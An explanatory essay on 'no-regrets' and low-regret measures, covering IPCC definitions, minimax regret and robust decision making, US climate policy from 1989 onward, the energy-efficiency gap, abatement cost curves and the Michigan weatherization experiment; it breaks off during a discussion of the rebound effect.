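# No-regrets measures in climate, nuclear and pandemic policy, and what they imply for AI strategy

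## What does "no-regrets" mean?

A no-regrets measure is an action whose benefits, its supporters claim, exceed its costs in every scenario they have considered, compared with doing nothing. The phrase became common in climate policy, where governments had to decide how much to spend on a problem whose size nobody knew, and it described the US federal approach to global warming from 1989 to 1992. Insulating a draughty public building is a typical example. If lower heating bills pay for the work, the owner gains even if the climate never changes. Planners in nuclear and pandemic policy have reasoned similarly, often without using the phrase, that a hotline between two capitals or a warehouse of medicine would cost little compared with the disaster it might prevent.

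AI strategists took up the idea because they disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make those systems behave as intended, and whether rival companies and states will cooperate. A convergent measure is one that strategists with opposing views on these questions all recommend, so they can act on it together before the questions are settled.

### Definitions from climate policy

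The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published several definitions. The IPCC (2007) defines a no-regrets policy as one that brings net social or economic benefits whether or not human-caused climate change occurs. The IPCC's *Annex II Glossary*, from the Fifth Assessment Report of 2014, instead has an entry for "low regrets policy", which it defines as a policy with net benefits under the current climate and a range of future climate scenarios. Despite their different names, both require a net benefit in today's climate, so a policy that loses a little money if warming doesn't occur meets neither definition. The later definition is weaker only because the "range of" future scenarios need not include all of them.

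Planners often use "low-regret" more loosely, for an action that has small costs in scenarios where it is not needed and large benefits in the others. This definition includes insurance, which the glossary definitions exclude. For example, a fire extinguisher that goes unused for twenty years is a small net loss, but few owners regret buying it.

A robust measure performs acceptably across many scenarios, though it may be best in none of them. The IPCC describes low-regret options as one example of robust strategies in a footnote to the *Summary for Policymakers* of its Sixth Assessment Report. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte lists no-regret strategies alongside four other methods: choosing reversible and flexible options, buying safety margins in new investments, preferring "soft" adaptation such as long-term planning, and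 shortening the time horizon of decisions. He wants all five because a bridge or a sewer will face a wide range of possible climates during its life, and engineers cannot get the figure they need from any single climate model. He therefore advises designers to stop optimising for one projected climate.

A later slide deck, Hallegatte (2010), gives examples of these differences. Better building norms and most disaster-risk reduction count as no-regret because they pay off in the present climate. Extra capacity in Copenhagen's drains is a low-cost safety margin. The city pays a little more now for capacity it may never use. Restrictive land-use plans are included because a city can later relax them, whereas it cannot easily remove a suburb from a flood plain. Such reversible measures have option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Hallegatte also considers Paris,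 which must choose an adaptation strategy for 2010–2025 before learning in 2025 what its future climate will be. Adapting too much would waste the investment, while adapting too little would leave high energy costs, uncomfortable homes and a large bill for retrofitting.

Economists who study emissions cuts use a narrower definition based on cost. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a section of the 2001 Third Assessment Report, defines these options as emissions reductions with negative net costs. By convention, the benefits exclude avoided climate damage, so a measure's other gains, such as lower fuel bills or cleaner air, must exceed its costs.

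Whether no-regrets options exist depends on whether the economy is already efficient, which is disputed. The IPCC explains this with a production frontier, a curve showing the most output an economy can produce at each level of emissions reduction. An economy on the curve can cut emissions only by giving up output, but one that is below it because of poor information, distorted prices or badly designed institutions can cut emissions and increase output at the same time. Top-down economic models assume an efficient starting point, so every emissions cut in them has a positive cost. Bottom-up studies, which examine technologies sector by sector, mostly assume an inefficient one and often find cuts that save money overall. Part of the disagreement over how many no-regrets options exist therefore comes from these different starting assumptions.

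The panel's next volume on mitigation, IPCC (2007), names three possible sources of a negative cost: market imperfections that a policy can correct, side benefits such as less local air pollution, and a "double dividend", in which a government uses revenue from a carbon tax to cut other taxes that distort the economy. It also records an objection to the third, that a government should cut harmful taxes anyway, so the gain should not be credited to climate policy. The same objection applies whenever supporters of a measure count a benefit that was available without it.

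### Regret in decision theory

All these definitions compare a measure with inaction. Decision theorists compare it with the best thing that anyone could have done. Write V(a,s) for the payoff of action a in scenario s. The regret of a in that scenario is

$$R(a,s) = \max_b V(b,s) - V(a,s)$$

where b runs over every available action, including a itself. Regret is zero when a was the best choice for the scenario that arrived, and otherwise it measures how much the decision-maker gave up. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 for using these numbers without probabilities: find each action's largest regret across the scenarios, then choose the action for which that largest regret is smallest. This is the minimax-regret rule.

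An invented example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose a government could face no harm, moderate harm or severe harm, and must choose between doing nothing, taking a cheap measure and taking a strong one. Each cell gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

| Action | No harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (2) | −10 (6) | −100 (80) | 80 |
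| Cheap measure | 2 (0) | −6 (2) | −90 (70) | 70 |
| Strong measure | −8 (10) | −4 (0) | −20 (0) | 10 |

The cheap measure beats doing nothing in all three columns, by 2, 4 and 10, so it is a no-regrets measure under any of the policy definitions. Yet if severe harm arrives, it leaves the government at −90 when the strong measure would have left it at −20, a regret of 70. The strong measure fails the no-regrets test because it does 8 worse than doing nothing when there is no harm, but Savage's rule selects it because its largest regret is only 10.

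The policy usage of "no-regrets" is consistent with the decision theorist's. It applies the same formula to only two options, the measure and inaction. If the strong measure did not exist, the cheap one would be the best choice in every scenario, so its regret would always be zero. Whether a measure counts as no-regrets therefore depends on who chooses the options to compare, and an official who wants to avoid a costly programme has a reason to leave that programme out.

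Minimax regret ignores probability. If the chance of severe harm were one in a thousand, and there were otherwise no harm, the strong measure would lose about 8 on average and the cheap one would gain nearly 2, but the rule would still recommend the strong one. Adding a third option can also reverse the rule's ranking of the first two. The rule is therefore a poor substitute for judgement about how likely the scenarios are, though it does require the comparison that the no-regrets label omits.

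### Robust decision making

Sometimes nobody can supply those likelihoods. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) contrasts two responses. In a "predict-then-act" analysis, experts first agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that best suits it, which gives them an incentive to sound more confident than they are. The alternative is to look for a policy that works well enough across many possible futures, and to plan from the start to change it as evidence comes in. One way to do this is robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

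The analysts start with a proposed policy and the goals that the people involved want it to meet. They list the uncertain quantities that could affect the result and build a simulation model connecting these to the goals. They then run the model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time, and store the results. At this stage they do not ask which combination is most likely.

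Practitioners call the next step scenario discovery. An algorithm searches the stored runs for the few uncertain quantities that best separate the futures in which the policy meets its goals from those in which it misses them. For example, it might find that a reservoir plan fails when river flow drops below some level while demand grows faster than some rate. Each scenario describes a way for the plan to fail and comes out of the analysis, whereas a conventional planner would write the scenarios at the start.

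The analysts use these weak points to revise the policy or propose alternatives, then test the new versions in the same way. If they use probabilities at all, they generally do so at the end, when the decision-makers are ready to choose between the remaining options. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, used the method with seven states to find strategies for the Colorado River Basin. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its national pledge under the Paris climate agreement.

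In the invented example, the method would start with a goal, such as never losing more than 30. Doing nothing and the cheap measure both miss this goal under severe harm, while the strong measure meets it in every scenario. The cheap measure is therefore no-regrets but not robust. If the chance of severe harm is above one in eight, the strong measure has a higher expected payoff than the cheap one, however the remaining probability is divided between the other scenarios. People who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on whether the chance is above one in eight.

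### Four conditions behind the label

Anyone who calls a measure no-regrets takes at least four things for granted, usually without stating them.

One condition for a no-regrets claim is that the calculation includes all the costs. In 2001 the IPCC observed that most costing studies of no-regrets options had not included all the external and implementation costs, and it repeated the point in 2007. Small omissions matter because the net benefit is often smallest if the harm never occurs. In the table, the cheap measure gains only 2 in that scenario. Another 3 in administration costs would turn the gain into a loss of 1, and the measure would no longer win in every scenario. It might still be a good low-regret measure, but its supporters would then have to argue about how likely the harm is, which they had hoped to avoid.

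The list of scenarios must also be complete, because a measure that does well in every listed scenario could still do badly in one that nobody listed. The easiest scenario to leave out is the one in which the measure itself causes the harm. The IPCC's diagram of climate risk originally had three components: the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recounts that the panel added human responses as a fourth only in the Sixth Assessment. Running thousands of simulations only partly solves this problem, because they can vary the quantities a model's builders included but can't reveal a danger the builders left out.

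The third condition is that nobody's reaction to the measure undoes the gain. A payoff table assumes that the probability of each scenario stays the same whatever the government does. But people take less care once they have protection (economists call this moral hazard), and rivals respond to what they see. Suppose that without any measure the chances of no, moderate and severe harm are 50, 40 and 10 percent. Doing nothing then has an expected payoff of −14, and the cheap measure −10.4. If the measure makes people complacent, so that the chance of severe harm rises to 15 percent and that of moderate harm falls to 35, its expected payoff drops to −14.6. That is slightly worse than the −14 from doing nothing, even though the measure still has the better payoff in every scenario. A real example is seawalls, which according to the IPCC reduce damage in the short term but can increase exposure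 to climate risks in the long term unless they are part of a long-term adaptive plan.

Finally, the same money, staff or political attention must have no much better use. This condition concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. If the government in the example could take both measures, and neither got in the way of the other, the cheap one might be harmless. If it has the money or the votes for only one, choosing the cheap measure means giving up the strong one, which leaves it 70 worse off when severe harm arrives. In 2001 the IPCC considered a broader definition that included part of this condition. Under it, a no-regrets policy would also have to leave open any still more beneficial outcome, for instance by avoiding irreversible investments. The panel noted that the literature on emissions cuts had not adopted that definition.

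## What did "no-regrets" do in early US climate policy?

On 30 January 1989, ten days after George H. W. Bush became president, his secretary of state, James Baker, addressed an IPCC meeting in Washington. He told delegates from more than 40 countries that they probably should not wait for scientists to settle every uncertainty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. In the weeks before the meeting, the State Department had warned in a briefing paper that "the costs of inaction will be too high".

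Baker also limited his call for early action to "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change", according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history by two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, Hecht and Tirpak. His examples were greater energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer and trap heat. Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, thought efficiency critically important but insufficient. He said that fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's energy and that industrialised countries were on course to burn 15 percent more by 2000.

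### From the Academy's estimate to the 1992 plan

In 1991 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the United States could reduce or offset its greenhouse gas emissions by 10 to 40 percent of the 1990 level at low cost, or even at some net saving. The percentage depended on how fully the government carried out each option. The Academy's follow-up paper, *Climate Change Policy* (1993), listed the options by cost, with negative figures for measures that save money.

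| Option | Net cost per tonne of CO2 equivalent | Largest possible cut (billion tonnes a year) | Share of US emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in homes and commercial buildings | −$62 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Vehicle efficiency, same mix of cars | −$40 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Industrial electricity efficiency | −$25 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Transport system management | −$22 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Power plant improvements | $0 | 0.05 | 1% |
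| Landfill gas collection | $1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| CFCs and related gases | $1 | 1.4 | 18% |
| Agriculture | $3 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Reforestation | $7 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Changes in electricity supply | $45 | 1.0 | 13% |

The first four options pass a strict no-regrets test and could together cut emissions by up to 23 percent. Whether landfill gas or tree planting passes depends on side benefits such as cleaner air, which the 1991 panel did not try to value.

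The Bush administration adopted the no-regrets test as policy. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) presented the administration's international environmental proposals in the summer issue of *Foreign Policy*. C. Boyden Gray was the White House counsel, so the phrase came from close to the president. Hecht and Tirpak write that US officials held to three principles in the climate treaty negotiations: governments should adopt programmes that were useful in their own right, count all greenhouse gases and not only carbon dioxide, and keep any targets voluntary. The officials largely succeeded. The UN climate convention that Bush signed in June 1992 asked developed countries to aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not bind them to do so.

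The convention also required national plans, and Bush's administration published its *National Action Plan for Global Climate Change* in December 1992. A 2009 Congressional Research Service review called the plan a "compendium" of emissions estimates and of activities that the government already had under way or expected to start. Research dominated the list, which also included proposals from the 1991 National Energy Strategy and EPA's voluntary programmes. The best known of these programmes, Green Lights, tried to persuade firms to install efficient lighting. The plan stated that it did not seek to identify or recommend additional policies.

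The other main component was the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the plan described eleven of its titles as "extremely important". The act set efficiency standards, funded research, and required the Department of Energy to draw up a least-cost energy strategy and an inventory of emissions. Congress had written it mainly in response to Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, and lower emissions were a side benefit of many of these provisions.

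The plan projected that its measures would reduce emissions in 2000 by 150 to 200 million tonnes of carbon equivalent. (One tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) Green Lights, power companies' programmes to reduce demand and some related standards were together expected to provide 17 to 50 million tonnes of the reductions. Standards limiting methane releases from landfill sites were expected to provide another 39 million. Although the plan was known for its voluntary programmes, this one set of rules accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the projected reductions. With all measures included, the plan forecast that emissions would rise by 1.4 to 6 percent over the decade, compared with 13 percent under business as usual.

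### Clinton's plan and the missed aim

On Earth Day in April 1993, President Clinton explicitly committed the country to returning its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Hecht and Tirpak write that his announcement moved the debate from whether to reduce emissions to how. Yet the *Climate Change Action Plan* of October 1993 mostly extended the approach he had inherited. Its nearly 50 programmes, most of them voluntary, included a "Golden Carrot" scheme to bring more efficient equipment to market, a plan to encourage employers to offer cash in place of parking subsidies, and help for farmers to use less nitrogen fertiliser.

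By 1997 the administration no longer expected to meet its aim. It had cut its estimate of the plan's savings from 109 to 76 million tonnes of carbon equivalent and raised its forecast of emissions without the plan by 157 million. It now expected emissions in 2000 to be 188 million tonnes, or 13 percent, above the 1990 level. The actual increase was about 14 percent. Officials blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's refusal to fund the programmes fully. Judging by their own figures, growth seems to have mattered far more than funding, since the change in the forecast was nearly five times the shortfall in savings. Even if every programme had achieved the savings projected in 1993, the forecast for 2000 would still have been about 155 million tonnes above the 1990 level.

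According to the Congressional Research Service, the two administrations could carry out a climate policy "without having to ask Congress for new authorities" because their plans relied on voluntary programmes and existing powers. That describes the plans accurately, but Clinton had also sought an energy tax in 1993, which Congress did not pass. Hecht and Tirpak list this failure among the difficulties his officials faced when they wrote the plan.

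The Senate took up the question of cost again in July 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate binding limits. It voted 95 to 0 for S.Res. 98, which stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution also called for a detailed cost analysis of any treaty a president submitted for approval. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as a demand to re-examine the Academy's claim that cuts would be cheap.

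The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Bush's voluntary plan dropped the 1990 benchmark and aimed instead to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 18 percent by 2012. Existing trends would have produced three-quarters of that cut. In January 2026, President Trump withdrew the United States from the 1992 convention itself (National Security Archive, 2026).

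### Why the test gives climate risk no weight

Suppose a measure costs C and brings benefits B that have nothing to do with climate. Let p be the probability of serious climate damage and D the damage that the measure would then avert. An ordinary expected-value test approves the measure if

$$B - C + pD > 0$$

The no-regrets test approves it only if

$$B - C > 0$$

The no-regrets test includes neither the probability of damage (p) nor its size (D), so the risk of climate change doesn't affect the result. For example, a hypothetical measure with a net cost of 1 and a 10 percent chance of averting 50 of damage has an expected value of −1 + 0.1 × 50, or +4, but it fails because it loses 1 if the damage never comes. It would still fail if the chance were 90 percent and the expected value +44. Under the ordinary expected-value test, it would pass at any chance above 2 percent.

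This is a problem for the research that made up so much of the 1992 plan, because information helps a decision-maker only if it can change a decision. In fiscal year 1991 the federal government spent a little over $1 billion on climate research, about 95 percent of it on physical systems such as the atmosphere and oceans. Those studies could show that warming was more likely or more damaging than people thought, but under a permanent no-regrets rule such findings would not have added any measures to the list. The research could help officials choose measures only if they were prepared to drop the rule later.

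Measures that pass the no-regrets test are still worth adopting. A government should remove a subsidy that encourages people to burn more coal, regardless of climate change. But it would be a mistake to adopt only such measures. *Economics of Climate Change* (1997) uses the example of fossil-fuel subsidies and adds that more policies are economically warranted once the analyst includes the benefits of climate protection.

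### The case for waiting

The administration's defenders could reply that no-regrets was only an interim rule. Baker proposed following it while scientists refined their knowledge, and the 1992 plan followed an IPCC recommendation that actions be flexible and phased, so governments could adjust them as understanding improved. Ignoring a risk for three or four years does much less harm than ignoring it for good, though the delay does more harm where people are building power stations that will run for decades.

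No one knew what stronger measures would cost, either. In 1990 the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that switching to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. The Congressional Budget Office later suggested that a gradual carbon tax would affect national output by 1 to 2 percent. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 percent within 25 years at minimal cost. An expensive rule based on the wrong estimate might have been hard to undo.

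The White House was also right to distrust the emissions forecasts. Its officials argued in 1992 that economic growth, population and fuel prices could push emissions to the top of the projected range. Emissions ended up well above that range. Governments that announced firmer goals also had trouble. By 1995 Canada expected to overshoot its target, Japan was projecting a 3.1 percent rise in carbon dioxide, and the European Community had not agreed on the carbon tax central to its policy.

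Some of the programmes probably achieved a good deal. In 1997 officials still expected Clinton's plan to cut emissions by 76 million tonnes, 70 percent of the original promise. This was a projection, however, and economists dispute how much efficiency programmes save in practice. Hecht and Tirpak also credit EPA's programmes and analysis with helping to persuade the United States to accept the convention.

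The defenders' best example is CFCs. A White House statement from shortly before 1990, archived by the American Presidency Project, cited Bush's commitment to phase them out by 2000 and put them at about a quarter of US greenhouse emissions. Scientists later lowered their estimates of how much these gases contributed to warming, but the phase-out was worthwhile for the ozone layer alone. The phase-out also relied on the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty with a timetable, and the administration refused to accept such a treaty for carbon dioxide.

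### The insurance argument

Other writers thought a government should spend something to reduce a serious risk, even if the money might be wasted. The climatologist Stephen Schneider had argued in *The Genesis Strategy* (1976) for keeping large margins of safety in whatever people need to survive, and he applied this to climate. The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels put the idea in the title of their 1992 book, *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. Like the unused fire extinguisher, such insurance fails the no-regrets test.

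The Academy panel agreed with them. The National Academies' 1991 report *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming*, the source of the 10 to 40 percent estimate, described spending on emissions cuts as protection against "the possibility of dramatic surprises" and concluded that "insurance is cheap". It recommended measures that served several goals and also some "whose costs are justified mainly by countering or adapting to greenhouse warming", but rejected very expensive options for the time being. Both administrations' plans relied on modest cuts costing little or nothing, but the panel that supplied the best-known estimate had advised the government to go further than no-regrets.

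The extra cost would have been small. In the cost table, the four options priced between $1 and $7 a tonne would together cost about $3.6 billion a year at full scale and cut US emissions by up to 27 percent. Excluding CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol was already phasing out, they would cost $2.2 billion a year and cut emissions by up to 9 percent. These are the panel's estimates and assume the largest possible cuts, but the extra cost per tonne could have been several times higher and still been modest for the US economy.

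Some supporters of energy efficiency thought there was no premium to pay. *Profitably Stabilizing Climate* (1992), from the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy research group, claimed that the premium was "actually negative", because the actions needed to stabilise the climate would save money anyway. If that were true, the insurance argument and the no-regrets test would support the same measures, and nobody would need to argue about climate science. But the case for acting would then depend entirely on the savings being real, whereas an insurance argument can still hold if costs turn out somewhat higher than expected.

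In *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objected that insurance is not worth buying if the premium costs more than the protection is worth. That is correct, and the expected-value test already includes this condition. In the invented example, a premium of 1 buys protection worth 5. To reject a particular policy on these grounds, someone must show that it costs too much or that the risk is too small. The objection is more useful as a warning against using the insurance argument loosely. A home insurer can price a policy from records of past fires, but nobody had such records for climate change, and an advocate who may assume any amount of damage can justify any premium. People who use the insurance argument should therefore give an estimate of p and D, however rough.

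### Did the framing cause the inaction?

The US government was reluctant to act on climate change before it adopted the "no-regrets" slogan. In March 1988, under President Reagan, the State Department official William Nitze told a UN meeting that any response to climate change would have to take account of "other social and economic goals". Hecht and Tirpak, who took part in the US discussions about creating the IPCC, assert that some agencies supported the panel partly because they expected it to slow the push for a treaty. The three most influential officials during the treaty negotiations, Bush's chief of staff, chief economist and budget director, worried about the cost of cutting emissions and about payments to poorer countries, and doubted that the science justified the expense. They would have had these objections whatever the policy was called.

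In April 1992, government analysts calculated that existing programmes would bring emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 percent of the 1990 level. Environmentalists and other governments assumed that Washington would now accept a target, since it seemed close to meeting one already. The White House still refused, because a binding target could force it to take costly steps if growth was faster than expected. This refusal is consistent with no-regrets reasoning, but a general dislike of regulation and binding commitments explains it equally well.

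Clinton's experience is clearer evidence against the framing being the main cause. He wanted the target and tried to pass an energy tax, which went beyond no-regrets, but Congress stopped him. He then returned to voluntary programmes because he could still pursue those.

On this evidence, "no-regrets" mostly described a decision that officials had reached for other reasons. The phrase probably also did some harm by making that decision easier to accept. Each administration could publish a plan that showed emissions at or near the 1990 level in 2000 without asking legislators to accept any cost. That postponed the argument about cost for several years, during which the forecasts proved wrong. An earlier request to Congress for mandatory limits might well have failed. The Senate rejected a mandatory cap-and-trade programme by 55 votes to 43 in 2003.

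## Do energy-efficiency measures pay for themselves?

The no-regrets plans of the 1990s relied heavily on energy efficiency. Most of the money-saving options in the National Academy of Sciences' 1991 estimate were efficiency measures, and both Bush and Clinton built voluntary programmes around such measures. These measures were no-regrets only if the savings were real. Engineers had calculated the savings from the physical properties of buildings and machines, but few people had checked the results against energy bills. Economists have since done so for several large programmes and found that households usually saved much less than the engineers predicted.

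### The energy-efficiency gap

The energy-efficiency gap is the difference between the efficiency investments that appear profitable and those that people and firms make. The gap appears to be large. According to EDF, an American environmental group, the consultancy McKinsey found zero-cost savings in the United States equal to more than 20 percent of total energy demand in 2020. Economists have also inferred from sales of efficient equipment that buyers typically demand an abnormally high return of 10 to 30 percent a year before they will pay extra for it.

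The size of the gap depends on what counts as the best level of efficiency, and Jaffe and Stavins (1994), in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, identified five definitions of that level. They also stressed the difference between market failures and other obstacles. Suppose a landlord buys a cheap boiler because the tenant pays for the gas. They could both gain from a better boiler if they could agree on how to share the savings, so a policy might help them. Suppose instead that a homeowner leaves her loft uninsulated because she doesn't want to spend two weekends clearing it. An engineer would calculate the same missed profit, but that calculation omits the value of her time, and a rule that forced her to insulate could leave her worse off.

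*Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2017) sorts explanations for the gap into market failures, behavioural explanations, and errors in models and measurement. Market failures include poor information, difficulty in borrowing, and landlords choosing the boiler when tenants pay for the heating. Behavioural explanations include shoppers who look at the price of a refrigerator and forget about the electricity. If the analyst has left out a cost or overstated the savings, the investment was never as profitable as it looked, and the estimate is the only thing that needs correcting.

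In *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, Allcott and Greenstone (2012) reviewed the evidence and found it hard to support claims that buyers widely pass up efficiency investments that would save them money. They also judged that much of the research fell short of modern standards. They distinguish two problems for governments to solve. The first is that energy users don't pay for the damage their pollution causes, which a tax can correct. The second is that some buyers do miss investments that would save them money, and here the government should first see whether better information is enough. If it isn't, subsidies or standards may be justified, and they do the most good when they reach the buyers who are making the mistake.

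Supporters of efficiency programmes disagreed. In *Is There an Efficiency Gap?*, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) argued that a wider range of data shows the gap is not small, and that nobody proposes efficiency policies for perfectly functioning markets. An economist writing in Brookings' *More on negative costs of reducing greenhouse gases*, however, doubted that firms pass up profitable savings. He added that if they do, climate policy has a bigger problem, because economists calculate the best carbon tax by assuming that firms respond rationally to prices.

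### How an abatement cost curve works

McKinsey made the gap famous with a chart called the marginal abatement cost curve. The National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) describes the usual method. The analyst lists measures that would reduce emissions, then calculates each one's net cost per tonne and how many tonnes it could avoid. Each measure becomes a bar whose width shows the tonnes avoided and whose height shows the net cost per tonne. The bars run from the cheapest on the left to the most expensive on the right, so a government can see how far it could cut emissions before the next tonne becomes too expensive.

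Each bar below the horizontal axis has a negative cost, which is a claim that the measure will save more money than it costs over a chosen period, after discounting future savings. This no-regrets claim depends on the assumptions behind the bar. Many curves leave out non-financial costs, such as the homeowner's time. Some also double count savings. A new furnace and thicker insulation may each save a fifth of a home's gas, but together they save less than two fifths, because an insulated house needs less heat from the furnace.

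The order of the negative bars is also unreliable, even when the data are accurate. *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) showed that the standard calculation can rank measures that cut emissions less above those that cut them more.

| Option | Money saved | Emissions cut | Net cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1 tonne | −$100 |
| B | $100 | 10 tonnes | −$10 |

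The curve puts A first because −$100 a tonne is lower than −$10, even though B saves the same amount of money and cuts emissions by ten times as much. If each option cost $100 instead of saving $100, the figures would be $100 and $10 a tonne, and the curve would correctly put B first. Dividing by tonnes makes sense when a measure costs money, because cutting more tonnes for the same money is a better deal. When a measure makes a profit, cutting more tonnes lowers the profit per tonne, so the better option looks worse.

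Taylor gives the example of two identical houses, one with gas heating and the other with electric. If the two fuels cost the same, insulating either house saves the same amount of money. At the time, electricity from the British grid caused more than twice the emissions of gas per unit of energy, so insulating the electric house would reduce emissions more. The curve would still rank the gas-heated house higher. It would rank a third house with almost carbon-free heating above both, although insulating it would hardly reduce emissions.

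Taylor also found a likely error in a curve that McKinsey produced in 2007 for the CBI, a British business group. Improvements to the structure of buildings came ahead of lighting, at about −€140 a tonne compared with −€115. Working backwards, he estimated that lighting saved both more emissions and more money per megawatt-hour of energy, about €62 against €51, so it should have come first.

Taylor argues that no other formula based only on cost and emissions fixes this problem. A good score should improve whenever a measure saves more money or cuts more emissions. It should also produce a ranking that both an investor who wants only profit and an environmentalist who wants only lower emissions would accept. He argues that a score can satisfy both people only if it depends solely on the ratio of cost to emissions, but any such score rewards smaller emissions cuts when costs are negative.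 He therefore recommends a partial ranking. Analysts first put in the top group every measure that no other measure beats on cost or emissions while at least matching it on the other. They then remove that group from the list and repeat the process.

A price on emissions would make it possible to rank every option. At $38 a tonne, option A would be worth $100 + $38 = $138 and option B $100 + $380 = $480. Taylor rejects this approach because people disagree about the right price. But a government has to choose some value, even a rough one, to compare profitable measures that differ in how much they help the climate. The no-regrets test doesn't require such a value, so both options can pass it without being ranked.

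The ranking error may do little practical harm. When Taylor reanalysed the ten profitable measures from one of his own earlier curves, only three changed position. Most of the measures saved electricity and so had the same emissions per unit of energy, which left cost alone to determine their order. The order also doesn't matter if a government intends to carry out every profitable measure, but it does if there is money for only some of them. Ward (2014), in *The failure of marginal abatement cost curves*, agreed that using the curves to rank negative-cost measures was "entirely inappropriate". Even a correct ranking would be of little use if the estimated savings were wrong.

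### The Michigan experiment

The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program has paid for efficiency work in the homes of more than 7 million poor households since 1976. An auditor inspects each house and enters the details into a computer model. Under the programme's own version of a no-regrets test, contractors then install only efficiency measures whose projected savings at least equal their cost. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) checked these projections in Michigan, where stimulus money had greatly expanded the programme.

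The researchers could not turn eligible families away from a federal programme, so they randomised which ones got help applying. They picked a quarter of about 34,000 households that seemed to qualify. Their staff made almost 7,000 initial home visits and more than 9,000 personal phone calls, and sometimes drove people to the agency's office. The remaining households could still apply on their own. The work was free and worth about $5,000 per home, yet only about 6 percent of the encouraged households got it, compared with about 1 percent of the others. The encouragement cost more than $1,000 for each home weatherised. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards and the deeds to their homes, so part of the explanation is probably the effort of applying, which an engineering model does not include.

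Because households were chosen at random for encouragement, the two groups should have used about the same amount of energy if the work had no effect. The economists therefore attributed the difference in energy use to the extra 5 percent of homes weatherized in the encouraged group. For example, if that group used 1 percent less energy, the work must have cut consumption by about 20 percent in those extra homes (0.01 ÷ 0.05). Their estimate was in fact about 20 percent, but it depends on so few homes that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 36 percent. A second comparison, with applicants whose homes had not been weatherized, gave a lower and more precise estimate of 8 to 10 percent.

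The 20 percent cut was worth about $233 a year, a useful sum for a poor family. But the homes saved only 17 million British thermal units of energy a year, 30 percent of the 56 million that the model had projected. Over 16 years, at a discount rate of 6 percent, the savings were worth $2,349, about half of the $4,585 that the work cost. At the top of the confidence interval, the measures would come close to paying for themselves on these assumptions, but the homes would still have saved only a little over half of the projected energy.

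Fowlie and colleagues also calculated annual rates of return, meaning the interest rate at which 16 years of savings would exactly repay the cost.

| Benefits counted | Return with projected savings | Return with measured savings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower household bills | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Lower bills and less pollution | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| Lower energy supply costs and less pollution | 3.1% | −7.8% |

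The last row shows the return to society. Part of a household's gas bill pays for maintaining pipes, which costs the same however much gas the household uses. When a household uses less, part of its saving is a cost passed on to other customers, so the economists valued gas at the wholesale price of $3.73 per million British thermal units instead of the $10.46 that households paid. Wholesale gas was cheap at the time, and a higher price would have improved the result, but the household's own return was negative even at the retail price.

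On Fowlie and colleagues' central assumptions, the programme cost about $201 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided, while the government then put the damage from a tonne at about $38. Someone who thinks the damage is more than $200 a tonne could still support the programme as climate insurance. But on the benefits the researchers counted, it did not pay for itself without a climate benefit, so it was not a no-regrets measure.

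Health benefits could change that conclusion. Evaluators for the Department of Energy claimed that a typical retrofit reduced the risk of death by an amount worth nearly $5,000, enough to cover its entire cost. Fowlie and colleagues traced this figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The evaluators relied on a series of assumptions to estimate deaths from the answers, and did not test whether the result was statistically significant. They also left out any harm from the higher levels of radon and formaldehyde that researchers had measured in weatherized homes.

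These are good reasons to distrust the figure, but they do not rule out health benefits from warmer homes. The Michigan families in a temperature survey already set their thermostats to around 70°F, which left little room for improvement. Home insulation trials in New Zealand reported health benefits, and insulation could plausibly do more good where homes are colder.

### Why the savings fell short

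The obvious possible explanation for the shortfall in savings is the rebound effect. When efficiency makes heating or cooling cheaper, people may use more of it and lose part of the energy saving. Surveyors in Michigan measured indoor temperatures on cold days. Weatherized homes were about 0.7°F warmer than other homes, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and their thermostats were set about 0.6°F lower.

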